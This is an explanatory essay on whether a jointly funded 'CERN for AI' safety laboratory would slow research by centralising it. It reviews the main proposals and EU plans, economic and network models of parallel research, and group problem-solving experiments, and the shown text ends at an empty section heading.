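# Would a CERN-style joint AI safety laboratory slow research by centralising it?

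## What is a CERN-style AI safety laboratory, and what would it centralise?

A CERN-style AI safety laboratory is a proposed research body in which several countries or organisations would jointly fund and govern work on making advanced AI systems safe. It is modelled on CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, which twelve countries set up in 1954 to do physics on a scale that none of them could afford alone. Researchers, think tanks and officials have proposed an AI counterpart since at least 2017, usually under the name "CERN for AI". Not all of these proposals are aimed at safety. Some versions would only study safety, others would also build AI systems to rival those of American and Chinese companies, and a few would move all of the world's most advanced AI development into one place.

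A common objection to a joint laboratory is that it would slow research, which advances faster when many groups try different things. How far this is true depends on what the laboratory centralises, because researchers can share a computer while following different research plans.

### What safety researchers do and what they need

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model, which means running huge amounts of text and other data through it on thousands of specialised chips and adjusting the weights a little at a time until its outputs improve. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models. Because a model's behaviour comes from training rather than a programmer's instructions, even its developers cannot tell what it will do by reading the code. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos,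 Pataki and colleagues, 2025) describes most advanced systems as "de facto black boxes".

Technical AI safety research is the attempt to make AI systems reliable and hard to misuse. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines the field as covering the study and testing of a model's characteristics, training methods that reduce risky behaviour, and precautions for deploying a model, such as security and monitoring. Much of the work is on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers and users intend. Interpretability is the study of how a model computes its outputs. Other researchers test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a chemical weapon or break into a computer network. Part of that testing is red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

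Researchers can often test for dangerous abilities by sending a model questions and reading its answers through an API, which lets outsiders use a model running on the company's machines. Ho and colleagues judge that this works effectively for such tests. Interpretability research needs more access, because researchers have to examine the model's weights and architecture, though Ho and colleagues add that an older, less sensitive model may be enough. Alignment research often involves training models. For example, to find out whether a new training method makes a model more honest, researchers have to train models with and without it and compare them, and a result from a small model may not carry over to a large one.

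Safety researchers don't have enough access to models or enough computing power. Companies guard their models' weights because anyone who copies them can run the model. An outsider with enough access might also clone a model from its outputs or work out how to build another. Ho and colleagues consider this both a commercial risk and a danger to the public.

Computing power is scarce because frontier models have become so expensive. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues project in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) that the cost of the most expensive training run will rise from $1.1 billion in 2026 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of the leading cluster of chips from $5.7 billion to $20.6 billion. Public machines are small by comparison. In early 2025 the European Union capped its investment in the computers of any one "AI factory", a public computing centre for start-ups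 and academics, at €400 million. Petropoulos and colleagues estimate that this would buy about 5,000 of the newest chips, at a time when private companies were building clusters of more than 100,000.

Those sums are what it costs to build frontier models. A laboratory that only studied such models could spend less, though how much less would depend on how many models it trained for its own experiments.

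### Five things a joint laboratory could centralise

To say that a laboratory "centralises" research can mean that it concentrates any of the following:

1. hardware, meaning the chips, data centres and networks on which researchers train and run models;
2. access to AI models, meaning who may question a frontier model or inspect its weights, and on what terms;
3. location, meaning whether the researchers work in the same place;
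4. funding, meaning whether the money comes from one budget; and
5. the agenda, meaning who chooses the research questions and methods.

A laboratory could centralise one of these without centralising all the others. Ten countries could buy a computer together and let every user pick a topic. They could also spread the staff over ten capitals and have one director decide what everybody works on. The second arrangement would narrow the research far more than a single campus of independent groups, even though its staff would be dispersed. If the worry is a loss of variety, the agenda matters most, followed by funding, because funders can usually influence the choice of topic. Hardware matters when it is scarce and somebody has to decide whose experiment runs.

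The phrase "CERN for AI" leaves all of this open. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy, in its invitation to a debate on the idea, asked whether the goal was a centralised facility, a distributed network or a cooperative funding mechanism. Wright complained in a 2023 project for an AI governance course that some proposals did not even make clear whether their aim was to promote safety or more powerful AI.

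The Simon Institute, a policy organisation in Geneva, has catalogued 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects that use the CERN label. According to *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the institute concluded that the label means completely different things depending on who uses it. This account of the catalogue is second-hand, from a reply under the post that the commenter drafted with the AI model Claude. The reply lists four meanings: a publicly funded counterweight to commercial laboratories, an international institute that tests models for safety, a means of keeping Europe competitive in computing, and a joint project to build frontier models. Only the testing institute is primarily a safety body.

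### The main proposals

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had sold an AI start-up to Uber, made the original call for a CERN for AI in a *New York Times* essay in July 2017. He was concerned that AI had stalled, not that it was unsafe. He argued that university laboratories were too small to combine all the components a reading machine would need, while corporate ones concentrated on narrow problems such as placing advertisements. He wanted an international project modelled on CERN, with its thousands of scientists and billions of dollars, to teach machines to read and make the results a public good. AI companies have since solved much of that problem without such a project, but the idea has spread. CLAIRE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, dates its own campaign to 2018, and its *CERN for AI* calls for publicly owned computing infrastructure and a research programme.

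The proposal closest to a pure safety laboratory came in 2023 from Ho and colleagues, a group that included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Their "AI Safety Project" would have large computers, its own engineers, and access to advanced models through agreements with AI companies. It would recruit leading experts to work together on making AI systems reliable and harder to misuse. The case for joint funding is that safety is a public good. Everyone benefits from a discovery no matter who pays for it, so each country or company has a reason to let others pay. Ho and colleagues were not sure the plan would work, because companies might refuse adequate access and the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies that build the models.

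In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, goes much further, proposing that a growing coalition of companies and countries merge their frontier work into one civilian project. The members would first develop secure chips and data centres, then work together on safety, and only after that build AI well beyond human intelligence and distribute its benefits. His argument for merging is that the best safety engineer can currently help only one project, which may not be the one with the most advanced model. The merged project is "possibly physically decentralized", so of the five items, the plan leaves only location open.

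The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has drawn up the most detailed plan for such a laboratory in Europe. Petropoulos and colleagues put its cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years. The laboratory would study interpretability and reliability, train large models, and develop applications and hardware. At least a quarter of its staff and computing budget would be reserved for the basic science of trustworthy AI, because Petropoulos and colleagues expect that money would otherwise go to work with quicker results. In-house teams at a central site would do the sensitive work, and partner institutions across Europe would do much of the rest.

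In their November 2025 blueprint, Abecassis and colleagues address what they call "bridge powers", mid-sized economies with real AI strengths but no hope of matching the United States or China alone. By their figures, the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%. The cost of using a model grows with the number of users, but training it costs a small country as much as a large one, so small countries gain by splitting the training bill. The blueprint's main aim is national sovereignty, although it also identifies reliable AI as a gap in the market.

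| Proposal | Safety research only, or frontier models too? | What it would pool |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus's 2017 call, in Asharq Al-Awsat | Neither in today's terms: research towards more capable AI | Funding, scientists and one tightly defined goal |
| AI Safety Project, Ho and colleagues | Safety research only | Computers, engineers, experts and access to companies' models |
| Merged project, Brundage | Both | Secure chips and data centres, security and safety expertise, and in time frontier development itself |
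| Plan for Europe, Petropoulos and colleagues | Both | Computers, funding and in-house teams, with other work at partner institutions |
| Blueprint for bridge powers, Abecassis and colleagues | Frontier models, with reliability as a selling point | Computers, researchers and data |

Only one of the five proposed laboratories would work solely on safety. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI researchers, co-wrote both that 2023 proposal and the 2025 blueprint for building frontier models, so the two approaches don't come from entirely separate camps.

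Other uses of the label differ even more. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) describes a single facility that would host the training of all frontier models. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) applies the label to an existing project, the International Computing and AI Network, a decentralised network for sharing computing power, data and talent.

### Two meanings of "slow"

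The claim that a joint laboratory would slow innovation can refer to safety research, meaning that methods for keeping AI systems under control would take longer to find, or to AI capabilities, meaning that more powerful models would arrive later. The objection about lost variety concerns safety research. Several supporters of a joint body want capabilities to advance more slowly.

Brundage argues that companies of similar strength cannot easily pause while they compete, whereas a single project with a clear lead could take its time on safety when it needed to. *We can prevent AI disaster*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a stricter scheme in which a joint laboratory called MAGIC would do all high-risk AI research, and a global moratorium would forbid everyone else to train models above a set amount of computing power. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis,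 the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause in building bigger models if every other major company agreed to one. He answered "I think so" and said he had long hoped that developers would collaborate scientifically as the technology neared human level, according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026).

By contrast, Marcus, the Centre for Future Generations and the bridge-power proposal would pool resources to get more capable AI sooner, at least outside the companies that now lead.

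A joint body could therefore slow AI and still be good for safety. If it halved the pace of capabilities progress and left safety research untouched, safety researchers would have twice as long before each new generation of models. But a single measure can slow both capabilities and safety research. MAGIC, for example, would share its breakthroughs with the outside world only after proving them safe. This would keep dangerous methods from spreading, but outside safety researchers could not check or build on the work in the meantime.

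### The objection and the pooled-hardware reply

The case against centralising starts from the fact that nobody yet knows how to make very powerful AI systems safe. Petropoulos and colleagues, who favour a large institution, themselves call the problem "uncharted scientific territory". A single body with a single agenda may therefore back the wrong approach, and there may be no independent group left to show it. The people who have publicly raised this kind of objection were mostly talking about AI research in general. Times Higher Education's *Scientists split as Europe paves way for ‘Cern of AI’* (2020) quotes Daniela Diaconu, scientific coordinator of ELLIS, a network of European AI laboratories, as saying that AI now covers so many needs that there is "no way to address them with a single organisation". Nuria Oliver, an ELLIS board member, preferred a network like the European Molecular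 Biology Laboratory, which has sites in several countries. Diaconu's reason applies only partly to safety, which is a narrower subject than AI as a whole, but the risk of backing the wrong approach applies fully.

The reply is that the expensive part of the research is the hardware, which researchers can share without giving up their own institutions or questions. Holger Hoos, a machine learning professor and co-founder of CLAIRE, came close to this position in the same Times Higher Education article. The hub he described would employ support staff and run computers but have no permanent academics. Leading scholars would receive large grants to work there part of the time, without having to relocate. Others would skip the hub. In Research Professional News' *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step* (2025), the commentator Koski argued that the EU should stop "reinventing the wheel" and build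 on EuroHPC, its existing partnership for shared supercomputers.

Hoos's version, however, would bring people together as well as pool hardware. It would hold up to 800 researchers, and part of the appeal for Hoos was that "you're surrounded by the top people". Hoos and a colleague at the confederation, Morten Irgens, later listed physical concentration among six reasons for CERN's success, in Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI* describes fragmentation as slowing progress, and recommends a central hub alongside distributed networks. So some of the people who want to share computers also want to bring researchers together.

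The reply also leaves out model access. A shared supercomputer lets a researcher train models or study those with public weights, but it does not give access to a company's private models. Chatham House, the London policy institute, says the needs of a CERN-like body include data centres, networks and an organisation to manage relations with commercial laboratories and states. That organisation would probably have to be joint even if nothing else was, because a company is unlikely to negotiate deep access separately with every university group that asks.

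### Official plans in late 2026

The European Union has gone furthest in turning the "CERN for AI" label into policy. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen proposed a CERN-like body for AI in her political guidelines of 18 July 2024 (Centre for Future Generations, *How the “CERN for AI” idea could become Europe’s path*, 2024). At the Paris AI summit in February 2025 she announced InvestAI, which totals €200 billion from public and private sources, including €20 billion of EU funding. Much of the effort has gone into "gigafactories", very large computing centres. In November 2025 Abecassis and colleagues expected five of them by 2027, each with more than 100,000 specialised AI chips.

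There is also a much smaller research side. The Commission's science advisers had recommended a distributed institute for AI in science. A Commission source told Science|Business that the most plausible path was a pilot within Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme, with expansion from 2028. The EU has since launched a pilot of this general kind, RAISE, described in the trade site Dataconomy's *EU launches €107M RAISE virtual institute to accelerate AI-driven science*. RAISE supports the use of AI in science, not research on AI safety. *The RAISE trilemma*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, warned that without more focus RAISE could end up as "everything and nothing at once". A separate Frontier AI Initiative is meant to try out new ways of building advanced models with partners inside and outside the EU. It would hand over successful ventures once "private capital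 can take over", a phrase that the same think tank's *Frontier AI Initiative* quotes with approval.

In Science|Business, Hoos and Irgens accuse the Commission of playing with words. They say the gigafactories are a series of supercomputers and the Commission's science programme is largely a bundle of grant competitions, whereas a real CERN would need a treaty between governments, stable public funding and independence from the Commission. They have a point about the label, although a critic of centralisation might prefer the Commission's version because it pools hardware and some money but leaves most researchers where they are. The Commission's version lacks a safety mission and any arrangement for access to the leading companies' models, the two features that set the laboratory of Ho and colleagues apart from an ordinary computing programme.

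## Why might several independent groups succeed where one would fail?

Researchers don't know which method would make advanced AI safe, so some of them will spend years on methods that fail, and somebody has to decide how many methods to try and how many people to put on each. Economists call trying several approaches at once parallel research. They and philosophers of science have built simple models of when it is worthwhile.

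### Nelson's fighter aircraft

The economist Richard Nelson published the classic analysis in 1961. It grew out of work at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) retells a worked example from it. The Air Force wants a new fighter but cannot tell in advance which designs will be good. Building and flying a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. The test flights reveal whether the design is good or poor, and each design has a 40% chance of being good. Finishing a good design takes another $50 million and 20 months, while finishing a poor one takes another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force can build one prototype and complete it whatever the tests show, or build several at once and complete a good one if there is one.

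| Prototypes built at once | Chance of at least one good design | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost if each month's delay costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | $90.0m | 58.0 months | $148.0m |
| 2 | 64% | $88.0m | 50.8 months | $138.8m |
| 3 | 78% | $90.8m | 46.5 months | $137.3m |
| 4 | 87% | $96.5m | 43.9 months | $140.4m |

The second prototype costs $10 million but saves $12 million on average, because it cuts the chance of having only a poor design from 60% to 36%. The third saves only $7.2 million, so it raises the total cost, but it also gets the aircraft ready more than four months sooner. If the Air Force would pay $1 million to save a month, it should build three.

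Scherer, an economist who had worked on the same problem in the 1960s, objected that Nelson left out an option. The Air Force could build one prototype, scrap it if it was poor, and start again with another design. With up to three attempts in a row, this costs $80.4 million on average, less than any option in the table, but takes 65.7 months. Parallel research therefore mainly saves time. It makes sense when the result is urgent or very valuable, as when the American government backed five ways of making bomb material in 1942. Trying one approach at a time is more sensible if each failure helps researchers choose what to try next.

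*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, an earlier RAND memorandum by Nelson (1959), gives three conditions that favour parallel projects: the advance sought is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system. AI safety meets the first two. It meets the third for experiments on small models, but not for those that require training a frontier model. In Nelson's scheme, the Air Force puts all its money into one aircraft after testing the prototypes, so his analysis supports funding several approaches in the cheap early stage and only one in the expensive late stage.

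In Nelson's example, a single buyer pays for every prototype, so central funding is compatible with parallel research as long as the funder pays for different designs. Scherer doubted that this would always happen. His calculations assumed that each attempt was independent, but he warned that this assumption might not hold when one organisation runs all the attempts and favours certain broad technical approaches.

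### Kitcher's chemists

The Air Force can order different designs, but most scientists choose their own methods. If they all weigh the same evidence and pick the method most likely to work, nobody tries the others. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher of science Kitcher argued that a scientific community can do badly for this reason even when each member behaves reasonably. He pointed to continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous proofs that no force could move the continents. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory anyway, and Kitcher thought science was better off for their stubbornness.

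To make the argument exact, Kitcher imagined chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build models. They all agree that X-rays are more likely to work, so they all use them. But only model-building would have succeeded, so they still haven't found the structure.

How should they have divided themselves? Let p be the chance that a method would work given unlimited labour. Kitcher supposed that n people using it have a chance of p(1 − e^(−kn)) of finding the answer, where k measures how quickly extra people help. The first few people add a lot to the chance and later ones add little. If there are N chemists, and the two methods cannot both be right, the best number to put on the more promising method is

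n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

where p₁ belongs to the more promising method and p₂ to the other. The community should split whenever ln p₁ − ln p₂ is smaller than kN. In words, it should split if it has plenty of people, if people make a difference quickly, or if the methods are not too far apart in promise.

Suppose there are 20 chemists, k is 0.2, and the underlying chance of working is 60% for X-rays and 30% for model-building. If all 20 use X-rays, the chance of an answer is 59%. If 12 use X-rays and eight build models, it is 78.5%. The eight add 24 percentage points by building models, but would have added only about four by joining the other 12 on X-rays. If there were only three chemists, all three should use X-rays, even though model-building might be the method that works.

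Kitcher also showed that scientists might divide themselves sensibly without anyone directing them. Suppose that whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and that everyone using the successful method is equally likely to be the winner. A crowded method then becomes unattractive because each person using it has a smaller chance of winning. In the example, self-interested chemists would settle at 15 on X-rays and 5 on models, which gives a 76% chance of an answer. This is close to the ideal, even though the chemists act from motives Kitcher considered base. A laboratory in which a director assigns the work would lose this self-correction and would have to rely on the director's good judgement instead.

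The result changes if a method needs a critical mass of people to make progress. In Kitcher's second version of the model, the chance of success rises slowly as people join a method, then quickly, then levels off. If the community is too small to staff even one method fully, everyone should work on the better one. If it can staff both, it should split, but it may fail to do so because one person who leaves the popular method achieves nothing alone. Kitcher's remedy, which he called "a certain amount of local autocracy", was for whole laboratories to switch, with the director taking the graduate students along. A community may therefore pursue more approaches if it consists of sizeable groups with their own leaders than if everyone chooses alone.

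### Independent chances and shared assumptions

Kitcher's two methods could not both be right, but often several methods could work. The benefit of trying several then depends heavily on whether they are likely to fail together.

If four research groups each have an independent 20% chance of solving a problem, the probability that all four fail is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41%. The chance that at least one succeeds is 59%.

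Now suppose that all four rely on the same assumption, for example that researchers can read a model's aims from its internal computations. The assumption has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, each group has a 40% chance of success, and if it is false, none can succeed. Each group still has a 20% chance overall, so a funder who assessed them one at a time would notice no difference. But the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁴), or about 44%. The drop comes from correlated failure, in which several approaches fail together because they share an assumption, a method or a tool.

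Adding groups does little to fix this. With eight groups instead of four, the chance of a success rises from 59% to 83% if they are independent, but only from 44% to 49% if they share the assumption. However many groups share it, the chance cannot exceed 50%. Changing what some of the groups assume helps more. If two of the original four rely on one such assumption and two on another, unrelated one, the chance is 54%, with no extra researchers. Counting institutions is therefore a poor way to measure variety, because four universities in four countries may share an assumption while two teams in the same building may not.

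By the same arithmetic, concentration can be the better choice. Imagine that one large programme, with all the money and computers, would have a 60% chance of success. To match it, four smaller independent groups would each need a chance p of about 20.5%, the point at which 1 − (1 − p)⁴ reaches 0.6. If each has only a 15% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 48%. If they also share the doubtful assumption, they cannot reach 60% however well they work.

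So the comparison depends on how much a group loses when it has a quarter of the resources. If the decisive experiment needs a very large computer, a group with a quarter of the budget may have no chance of success. But a small group may do nearly as well as a large one if the obstacle is a missing idea, and four small groups would then have a clear advantage. The large programme could also divide its staff among several approaches, and part of its 60% would then come from parallel research too.

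### Reliability at the price of speed

These calculations assume that people can recognise a success. Kitcher explicitly assumed that any answer the chemists reach is recognisably right or wrong. That may be true of answers about a molecule, but it is doubtful for AI safety, where a training method can look successful because a model behaves well in the tests that researchers happened to run.

Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, begins with four medical researchers and a new treatment that might be better or worse than the old one. They initially put the probability that it is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. The two optimists try it, and the two sceptics stay with the old treatment. The new treatment is better, but by bad luck both trials come out slightly against it, which would happen 16% of the time. When all four hear both results, even the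 most optimistic researcher's estimate drops to 0.46. All four then use the old treatment, so nobody runs the further trials that could reveal the mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had known only her own result, her estimate would have been about 0.56, and she would have tested the new treatment again.

Zollman, also a philosopher, turned this into a computer simulation, using a model from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. The old treatment has a known success rate. The new one is either a little better or a little worse, and in the simulation it is in fact better. Each researcher starts with a random degree of confidence in it, and every round then has three steps:

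1. Each researcher uses the treatment that he or she currently thinks better.
2. Those who use the new treatment get results, which are partly a matter of luck.
3. Each researcher updates his or her confidence by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, using his or her own results and those of neighbours in the network.

The simulation stops when everyone has abandoned the new treatment, or when everyone is more than 99.99% sure that it is better.

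Zollman compared a ring, in which each researcher hears from two neighbours; a wheel, which is a ring with one member connected to all the others; and a complete network, in which everyone hears from everyone. Across 10,000 runs at each group size, the ring reached the truth most often and the complete network least often, but the complete network was fastest and the ring slowest. Zollman then tested every possible network of three to six researchers. Among those with six, the best predictor of success was the share of possible links that were missing, and groups with fewer links were more reliable.

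Results that are disappointing by chance spread through the same links as good information. In a complete network, where everyone shares results with everyone else, a few such results reach everyone at once. After a disappointing round, about four times as many researchers changed treatment in the complete six-person network as in the most reliable one. When only one person was still testing the new treatment, that person was almost three times as likely to stop in the next round in the complete network. In a sparse network, some people keep working on the unpopular option long enough to correct the error, but news of real success also spreads slowly.

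The usual example is the history of research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined more than 1,000 stomach biopsies, found no bacteria living there, and concluded that earlier sightings were contamination. He had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. Few researchers returned to the theory that bacteria cause ulcers until the late 1970s. Two who did, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, won the Nobel Prize in 2005 for showing that a bacterium causes most ulcers. Historians have questioned whether Palmer was to blame, because the theory may have lost most of its support before his study appeared.

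Zollman's result complicates the charge that centralisation slows research. Variety saves time but costs money in Nelson's example, whereas in Zollman's it slows agreement and prevents errors. A joint laboratory that put everyone in constant contact might agree on a method sooner than scattered groups would, but with a greater risk that the method was wrong. For safety research, the extra speed might not be worth that risk, since an AI developer might rely on the mistaken method when deploying a powerful system. But slow agreement is dangerous too if developers deploy such systems before the researchers have finished.

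Zollman's networks also differ from laboratories in that every researcher, even in the complete network, chooses what to test. The networks vary in how much each researcher hears about other people's results. Institutionally independent groups that read each other's papers on the day they appear therefore form something close to a complete network. Splitting a joint laboratory into ten national institutes would not make the network sparse unless the institutes also stopped sharing results.

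### How hard does the problem have to be?

Zollman originally reported that the ranking of the three networks held for any setting of the model. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the simulations with a wider range of values and found that the ranking mostly did not hold. In Zollman's version, the old treatment works 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. With ten researchers running 1,000 trials each per round, the ring's advantage shrinks to less than two percentage points if the new treatment works 51% of the time, and disappears at 52.5%.

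The number of researchers also matters. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, researchers in the complete network find the truth 99.12% of the time and those in the ring 100%. But the ring takes 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete network. Almost nobody would accept a wait about a hundred times as long to gain less than one percentage point in reliability.

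Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that limiting communication helps only when learning is especially difficult because the options are nearly equal, there are few researchers, and each collects little data at a time. Otherwise it slows everyone down. They never saw the ring do clearly worse than the complete network in Zollman's model, but more communication does help in other models, including one where researchers regularly try the option they think is inferior and another where biased members try to sway the rest.

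They also point out that a community can guard against premature agreement while still sharing all the evidence with everybody. Some researchers can be stubborn or make a habit of exploring unpopular options, and the community can demand more data before it accepts or rejects a theory. These remedies would also suit a joint laboratory, which could share results freely and still reserve staff for methods that most of its members doubt.

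Zollman has since accepted that how much diversity helps depends mainly on the problem's difficulty. In a recent survey of the field, *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), Zollman writes that diversity has little benefit in easy problems and that preserving it delays consensus. Laboratory experiments with human groups broadly support the idea that limiting information can sometimes help. In most of the models, the benefit seems to come from transient diversity, in which a group explores rival options for a while and then converges. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many apparently different remedies, from stubborn individuals to sparse networks, work this way.

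Zollman's model does not cover the harder uncertainty in AI safety, which is whether a method that works on today's models will work on much more capable ones. In the model, misleading results arise by chance, and enough further trials will correct them. Researchers can repeat many experiments on AI models thousands of times, so by that standard the problem looks easy and free communication looks best. But repeating the same experiment does not show whether a method will work on more capable models. If every group uses the same flawed test, more trials will only make them more confident in the wrong answer, and a sparser network would not help either. Someone would need to use a different test. This is the shared-assumption problem again, and it supports variety of methods much more than it supports keeping groups apart.

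### Hong and Page's theorem

Researchers in Zollman's model have two options, but most real problems have many more. Researchers who start from different places or search in different ways may find different options. In 2004 the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page published a theorem about this, often summarised as "diversity trumps ability".

The theorem concerns a finite set of possible solutions, each with a score, and one of them best. A problem-solver is a rule that starts from any solution, moves to one at least as good, and stops. A group works by passing its current solution around until no member can improve it. Hong and Page assume that:

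- no type of solver reaches the best solution from every starting point;
- whenever the group is at any other solution, at least one type of solver can improve on it; and
- one type of solver has a higher average score than every other type.

The theorem applies to a large pool of solvers drawn at random, with repeats allowed. With probability one, there is a pool size and a smaller group size for which a randomly drawn group does better than an equally large group of the pool's best individual performers. Hong and Page also simulated solvers searching a circle of 2,000 randomly scored points by looking a few fixed distances ahead. On average, random groups did better than groups of the best individual solvers.

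The mathematician Abigail Thompson replied in 2014 that the theorem is trivial and does not show what its summary claims. There are only finitely many types of solver, so a big enough pool contains many copies of the best type. The "best performers" are then all identical, and ten of them get stuck where one would. A big enough random group contains every type, and Hong and Page assume that some type can always make an improvement. The theorem therefore compares a group that has every method with a group that has only one. Thompson also argued that the simulation illustrated the usefulness of randomness in searching rather than of diversity among people.

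Thompson is right that the theorem gives no general reason to prefer varied researchers to able ones. Able researchers differ from one another, and a real group may get stuck on an answer that none of its members can improve. The extreme case still describes a risk for a laboratory that ranks all applicants by one test and hires from the top, because people who do well on the same test may think alike. The theorem does not show how alike they would be, which can only be learned by studying people.

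Later simulations support a weaker claim. Modellers often picture the scores of possible solutions as heights in a landscape. Zollman's survey reports that diversity helps when the landscape is rugged, with many peaks on which a searcher can get stuck, and makes little difference when it rises smoothly to one summit. In the simulations in *Better than Best*, group members can copy one another's solutions. Groups whose members pick at random among the solutions better than their own can outperform groups whose members always copy the best one available, because always copying the best brings everyone to the same peak before they have looked at the others.

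### Duplication, scale and copying

Most of these models largely leave out the drawbacks of running separate groups, such as duplicated work. Scherer compared research projects to darts thrown at random at a board with 100 squares, each worth a different amount. After 100 throws, about 36 darts had landed on a square that an earlier dart had already hit, so they earned nothing. Researchers who know what others are doing can avoid some of this waste. Competition may increase it. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* presents a model in which uncertainty justifies some duplication, but competing firms can produce too much of it.

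Repeated work is less wasteful when results are unreliable. In Scherer's experiment a second hit is worthless because the first has already won the prize, whereas in Zollman's example a second trial of the new treatment could have kept it from being abandoned. A joint laboratory that removed every overlap would save money but be less able to notice mistakes. Repetition is useful when a second group deliberately checks an important result, preferably by another method.

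Kitcher's model accounts for the minimum scale a group needs to do useful work, which Zollman's leaves out. In Zollman's model, every researcher can run trials, however few researchers there are. In AI safety, a group may need engineers, chips and access to a frontier model before it can test its idea. Splitting a budget into shares too small to cover these needs creates more groups, but fewer of them can test their ideas. Pooled hardware could lower the minimum each group needs.

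Copying is harder to detect, because the groups involved may look independent. Economists use a model called an information cascade to describe how it can arise among sensible people. Zollman's survey gives an example with a bag of red and blue marbles. Each person privately draws three and then announces which colour they think is more common in the bag. You are fourth in line and draw two blue and one red, but the three people before you have all said red. The first must have drawn mostly red. The second may have drawn two blue, as you did, and followed the first, and the third would probably have said red whatever they drew. You say red too, and so does everyone after you, so a long line of people appears to agree even though the agreement may rest on one person's three marbles.

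Research groups can converge on one approach if they choose methods by watching what respected groups choose. Each new group that adopts the popular approach looks like further evidence for it, and funders may treat it that way. In the worst case, ten groups with separate budgets and directors all depend on the same approach working.

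## What do experiments and publication records show about large or centralised research?

In Zollman's simulations, researchers who heard about every result sometimes gave up on a good idea too early. Real researchers may behave differently, so experimenters have tested this by giving groups of people a problem and controlling who could see whose answers. Sociologists have also searched millions of publications for differences between the work of large and small teams. None of these studies is about AI safety, and hardly any compare a central laboratory with independent groups, so they are only indirect evidence on the question.

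### Three tests of well-connected groups

Lazer and Friedman (2007), in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation*, simulated problem-solvers looking for the highest point on a rugged landscape. Each copied its contacts' best solution if that beat its own, and otherwise tried a small change. When everyone could see everyone else's solution, the group improved quickly and then stopped, because all its members had gathered on the same middling peak. The group improved more slowly but ended up higher when each member could see only its nearest neighbours.

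Mason and Watts (2012) ran a similar experiment with people, in *Collaborative Learning in Networks*, and got the opposite result. Groups of sixteen players searched a hidden map online for the spot with the highest payoff. After each of 15 rounds, every player saw where three others had searched and what they had found. Mason and Watts arranged these contacts into eight different networks, so that news of a discovery reached the whole group quickly in some and slowly in others. Groups in the faster networks scored more, even on complicated maps.

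He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026), in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, reanalysed 232 of these games. The average distance between two players ranged from 2.2 to 3.9 steps, depending on the network, and each extra step was associated with a loss of 4.65 points per round. The evidence is weaker than the number of games suggests, because there were only eight networks. Chance would produce an effect this large about 1% of the time if each game counts as a separate observation, but 8% of the time if each network counts as one.

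The scoring also matters, because players earned points in every round, so a group could do well by finding a good spot early even if it never found the best one. According to *Problem Complexity in Parallel Problem Solving* (2014), the well-connected groups were not significantly more likely to find the best spot. Finding the best spot is arguably the more important outcome for safety research, because everyone can adopt a good method once one group has found it.

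Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, found that partially connected groups had an advantage. They divided 144 students in Montpellier into 24 groups of six. Each student had 72 attempts at mixing a remedy for a virtual virus, using three ingredients at a time. Two of the 56 possible starting mixtures unlocked a new ingredient. One of these, A1, opened a line of better remedies that led to A2 and A3. The other, B1, led to B2 and B3. To get further, a player needed both A3 and B3.

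In 12 of the groups, everyone saw the other five members' results after each attempt. The other 12 groups worked as three separate pairs for the first 36 attempts, and then individual players briefly visited other pairs.

| Type of group | Found A3 | Found B3 | Found both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 50% | 33% | 0% |
| Partly connected | 92% | 67% | 58% |

The fully connected groups were ahead at first, but they reached their best remedy after an average of 35 attempts and then stopped improving. A group that had gone some way down one line could switch to the other only by accepting worse scores for a while, which players were reluctant to do. All seven partly connected groups that found both A3 and B3 went on to combine them.

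Five partly connected groups failed. In three of them, all the pairs happened to follow the same line, so they had nothing to combine. Separation made variety more likely but didn't guarantee it, and a coordinator who assigned one pair to each line would have done better than chance. Derex and Boyd also designed the game so that progress required both lines, which put any group that stuck to one at a disadvantage. They warn that outside the laboratory, small isolated groups may lose skills or invent things more slowly, and they expect some middle level of contact to be best.

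### Why the results conflict

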